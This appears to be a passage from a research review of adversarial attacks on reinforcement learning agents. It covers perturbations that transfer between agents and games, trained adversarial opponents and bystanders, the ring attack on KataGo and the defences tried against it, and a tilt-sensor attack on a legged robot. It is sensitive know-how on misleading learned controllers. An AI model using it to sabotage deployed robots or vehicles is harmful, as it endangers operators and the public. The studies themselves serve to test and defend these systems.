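Pan and colleagues repeated the easier version, with a substitute agent trained in the same environment and with the same algorithm as the victim. They compared it with an attacker that has no substitute but can query the victim. This attacker estimates the gradient by finite differences, nudging each input up and down and recording how the victim's output changes. The table shows the victim's reward over the first 500 frames, with ε = 0.05 for driving and 0.005 for the other tasks.

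| Task | No attack | Gradient from the victim | Gradient from a substitute | Gradient from queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (TORCS) | 571 | 6 | 45 | 12 |
| Pong | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 |
| Enduro | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| Hopper | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |

Using the substitute instead of the victim's own gradient preserved 93% of the damage in the driving task and increased the damage on HalfCheetah. The increase is possible because the fast gradient sign method only approximates the best perturbation, so full access to the victim does not guarantee the strongest attack.

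An attacker that can query the victim does not need an attack that transfers, but it needs many queries. A picture of 84 by 84 pixels requires 14,112 queries per frame, two for each pixel. Pan and colleagues reduced this to between about 3,500 and 6,000 by starting from random pixels and testing the neighbours of those that mattered. Using this method to build a fixed pattern from 12 frames takes roughly 71,000 queries in total, after which the attacker needs no more. In the driving task, the fixed pattern cut the victim's reward to 29.

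*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses no queries. Its attacker has only recordings of a robot behaving safely. From these it learns a model of the safety rules the robot seems to follow, a model of how the robot's actions change what it observes next, and a substitute for the robot's controller. The attacker looks for actions that would lead to an unsafe observation, then uses the substitute to find a perturbation that should cause such an action. It never tests the perturbation on the victim beforehand, so the attack succeeds only if the perturbation transfers from the substitute to the victim.

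Wu and colleagues report that attacks developed against victims trained with the algorithm A2C also sharply reduced the returns of victims trained with other algorithms, but had to strike more often. Measuring only the drop in returns would not show this difference.

### A new task

A perturbation can even work in a game it was not computed for. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, took one random frame from one Atari game, computed a small perturbation that changed the victim's action there, and added it to every frame of another game. The same perturbation can be added in both games because Atari agents receive inputs of the same format. A perturbation computed for Cart Pole, where an observation is four numbers, could not be added to an observation in Mountain Car, which has only two.

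Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means that the victim does as badly as if it always chose the worst action. Korkmaz kept the perturbations small enough that random noise of the same size had little effect. The table gives the average impact over ten episodes, for perturbations computed with a method that favours changing few pixels.

| Game under attack | New perturbation for every frame | One perturbation from the same game | One perturbation from another game | Random noise |
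|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In James Bond, one fixed perturbation did far more damage than a new one for every frame. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the victim towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the new ones pushed it towards a different wrong action each time. In Crazy Climber, the repeated action left the victim stuck in one place. Choosing the best perturbation for each frame can therefore work poorly over a whole episode, and the same criticism motivated the 2020 proposal.

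Korkmaz concludes that agents in different games learn to rely on the same fragile features of their inputs. The evidence for this depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With another standard method, perturbations from other games had an impact of 0.92 in Road Runner and 0.97 in Pong, but only 0.02 to 0.04 in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot, where they had no more impact than random noise.

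Perturbations computed on ordinary victims also affected adversarially trained victims. In three games, the impact was 0.40 to 1.00 when the perturbation came from the same game and 0.24 to 0.66 when it came from a different one. Random noise had an impact of at most 0.06.

### Attackers that play against the victim

An attacker that shares an environment with the victim can mislead it without access to its inputs. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained attackers to play as the victim's opponent in simulated robot games. The victim sees the attacker's true position, but the attacker moves into positions that confuse the victim. The attacker is limited only by the rules of the game, with no perturbation limit or penalty for attacking.

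The victims had trained by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves, for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. The attacker, playing the blocker, lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

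Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, although it did worse against a normal blocker. The attacker had therefore been winning by changing what the runner saw, rather than by physically stopping it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games.

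The success of a learned attack can depend heavily on the individual victim. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games when it tried to tackle the kneeling opponent. Two other victims had trained in the same way from different random starting points. Attackers using the tactic won only 62% and 45% of games against them, fewer than normal opponents did.

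Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But new attackers, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the original attacker had. Training against a stronger victim led them to a more general attack, which was to trip the runner instead of confusing it. This attack also beat the original runner.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders, rather than opponents or teammates, as attackers. Examples are neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II and other cars on a simulated motorway. A bystander often can't see the whole scene or the victim's reward, so the attackers learn a model that estimates their own reward from what they can see. The model is trained on whether the victims failed at their task.

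The attacks cut the victims' success rate from 95–100% to 10% or less on four StarCraft maps, from 100% to 12% on the motorway, and from 72% to 28% at a road junction. Peng and colleagues trained new attackers for every scenario, so the training method works in many settings, but whether a trained attacker transfers remains untested. They also found that more bystanders do more damage, and warn that too many could attract attention, which their reward does not penalize.

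### The Go attack on other programs

The most detailed evidence on whether learned attack policies work on new victims comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It chose its moves by searching ahead, using that network to predict KataGo's replies.

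The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. The attacker was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

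Wang and colleagues then let the same attacker play two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Because the attacker loses to amateurs, even these few wins show that both programs share the weakness. But the attack lost most of its strength. The attacker still predicted that its opponent would reply like KataGo, and was often wrong.

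Attacks did not always transfer even between versions of KataGo. An attacker trained against the latest version also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against a much earlier one. An attacker trained against that early version did badly against both later ones.

The tactic transferred to other programs much better than the trained attacker did. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the rings without a computer's help. The researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the tactic against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person can adjust to unexpected replies, but the trained attacker kept relying on its model of KataGo, so its low win rates against other programs greatly understate how vulnerable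 they are.

### Defences in Go and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used rings but built them slightly differently.

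*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. One retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536. A new attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. This attacker trained with 6% as much compute as its victim and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

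The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training, in which the victim learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new victim. The final victim beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won 42% of games against it even when the victim searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate victims, using less than 5% of the victim's training compute. It won 81% of games when the victim searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder.

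In these rounds, attackers usually beat older victims but lose to newer ones, so whether an attack transfers can depend on the order of training. An attack learned against a well-defended victim tends to work on that victim's less experienced predecessors.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. They trained it on its own games, without any data from KataGo. The original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 positions per move, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536. The weakness survived the change of architecture, but the attacker needed retraining to exploit it fully. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never learn to deal with such rings.

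### From simulation to real robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) transferred a learned attack policy from a simulator to a physical robot. The victim was a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had performed well in a competition in underground terrain. The attacker altered the robot's tilt readings by up to 3 degrees and sent it misleading walking commands. The attacker received a penalty at every time step if the robot had not fallen, and small rewards for tilting, shaking or overloading it.

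Attackers trained only in this way switched rapidly between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized the weights of the attacker's network to limit how sharply its output could change. This made the training objective a weighted sum of damage and plausibility.

The results on the real robot closely matched the simulation. With tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance in both settings, though the real test stopped just before the robot hit the ground. With the errors scaled down to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. These perturbations were realistic in size, since ordinary errors in the robot's tilt estimate reach almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground. Because both settings used the same controller, the test shows that the attack transfers to a physical robot but doesn't show that it transfers to a new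 victim.

Shi and colleagues also tried an attacker whose reward was the negative of the controller's training reward, the simplest damage measure in the 2020 formulation. It made the robot walk badly but did not topple it. The training reward mostly measured how well the robot followed commands, and a fall ended the episode with a reward of zero. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce the victim's return without causing the accident that matters to the operator.

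The defence worked better here than in Go. Shi and colleagues trained the controller further, with attacks in 5% of the simulated runs, and then trained new attackers against it. The new attackers failed in simulation and on the real robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The comparison with Go is loose, because these attackers had far less freedom than a Go player and the researchers made fewer attempts to defeat the new controller.

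Pan and colleagues tested a printed picture on a small toy robot that steers by camera. They computed the picture to work even when partly hidden, rotated, or brighter or darker than intended. They placed the robot at 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. The picture caused the intended bad action in 55% of cases when it was directly in front of the robot, and in 33% to 48% when it was to the side, above or below. A version computed from queries alone reached 50% in front and 29% to 38% in the other positions.

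Those rates are far below the near-total damage of the digital attacks. The robot also has only three actions, so a fair test would compare the rates with how often it takes the same action in front of an ordinary picture. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can affect a robot without breaking into its software.

### Damage and cost on a new victim

No published study appears to have trained an attack policy on both damage and attack effort and then measured both on a different victim. Domico and colleagues tested such an attacker on new pictures, and Shi and colleagues trained one with a smoothness penalty and tested it on a real robot. Both tests used the classifier or controller that the attacker had trained against.

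Evidence about damage alone cannot fill this gap. In an earlier example, attack policy B did 7 points of damage at a cost of 3, and was the best choice for weights between 0.3 and 0.4. Suppose a second victim recovers from most of B's perturbations, so that B does only 1 point of damage at the same cost. B's score falls from 10w − 3 to 4w − 3. At w = 0.35, the score falls from 0.5 to −1.6, so the attacker would do better not to attack. Against this victim, B is worth using only if w is above 0.75.

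The number of perturbations may change too, because an attack policy reacts to what the victim does. An attacker that stops once the victim is in trouble may make three perturbations against a fragile victim, but more against one that keeps recovering. B might then make nine perturbations and do 1 point of damage.

The ranking of attack policies can also change between victims. Suppose a policy D does 5 points of damage at a cost of 4 against both victims. B dominates D against the first victim. Against the second, B does only 1 point of damage at a cost of 3, so D is on the Pareto front and is better than B for any weight above 0.2. An attacker that kept only the policies on the first victim's front would have discarded D.

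A direct test would therefore keep a varied set of trained attack policies, including some not on the front, and run each unchanged against several victims. It would record damage and cost separately for every policy-victim pair. Comparing the transferred policies with attackers trained from scratch on each new victim would show how much damage they lose at a given cost. Comparing them with random perturbations of equal cost would show how much of their damage comes from learning. Detectability would also need to be measured again, since a detector such as that of Majadas and colleagues learns what is normal from recordings of one victim.
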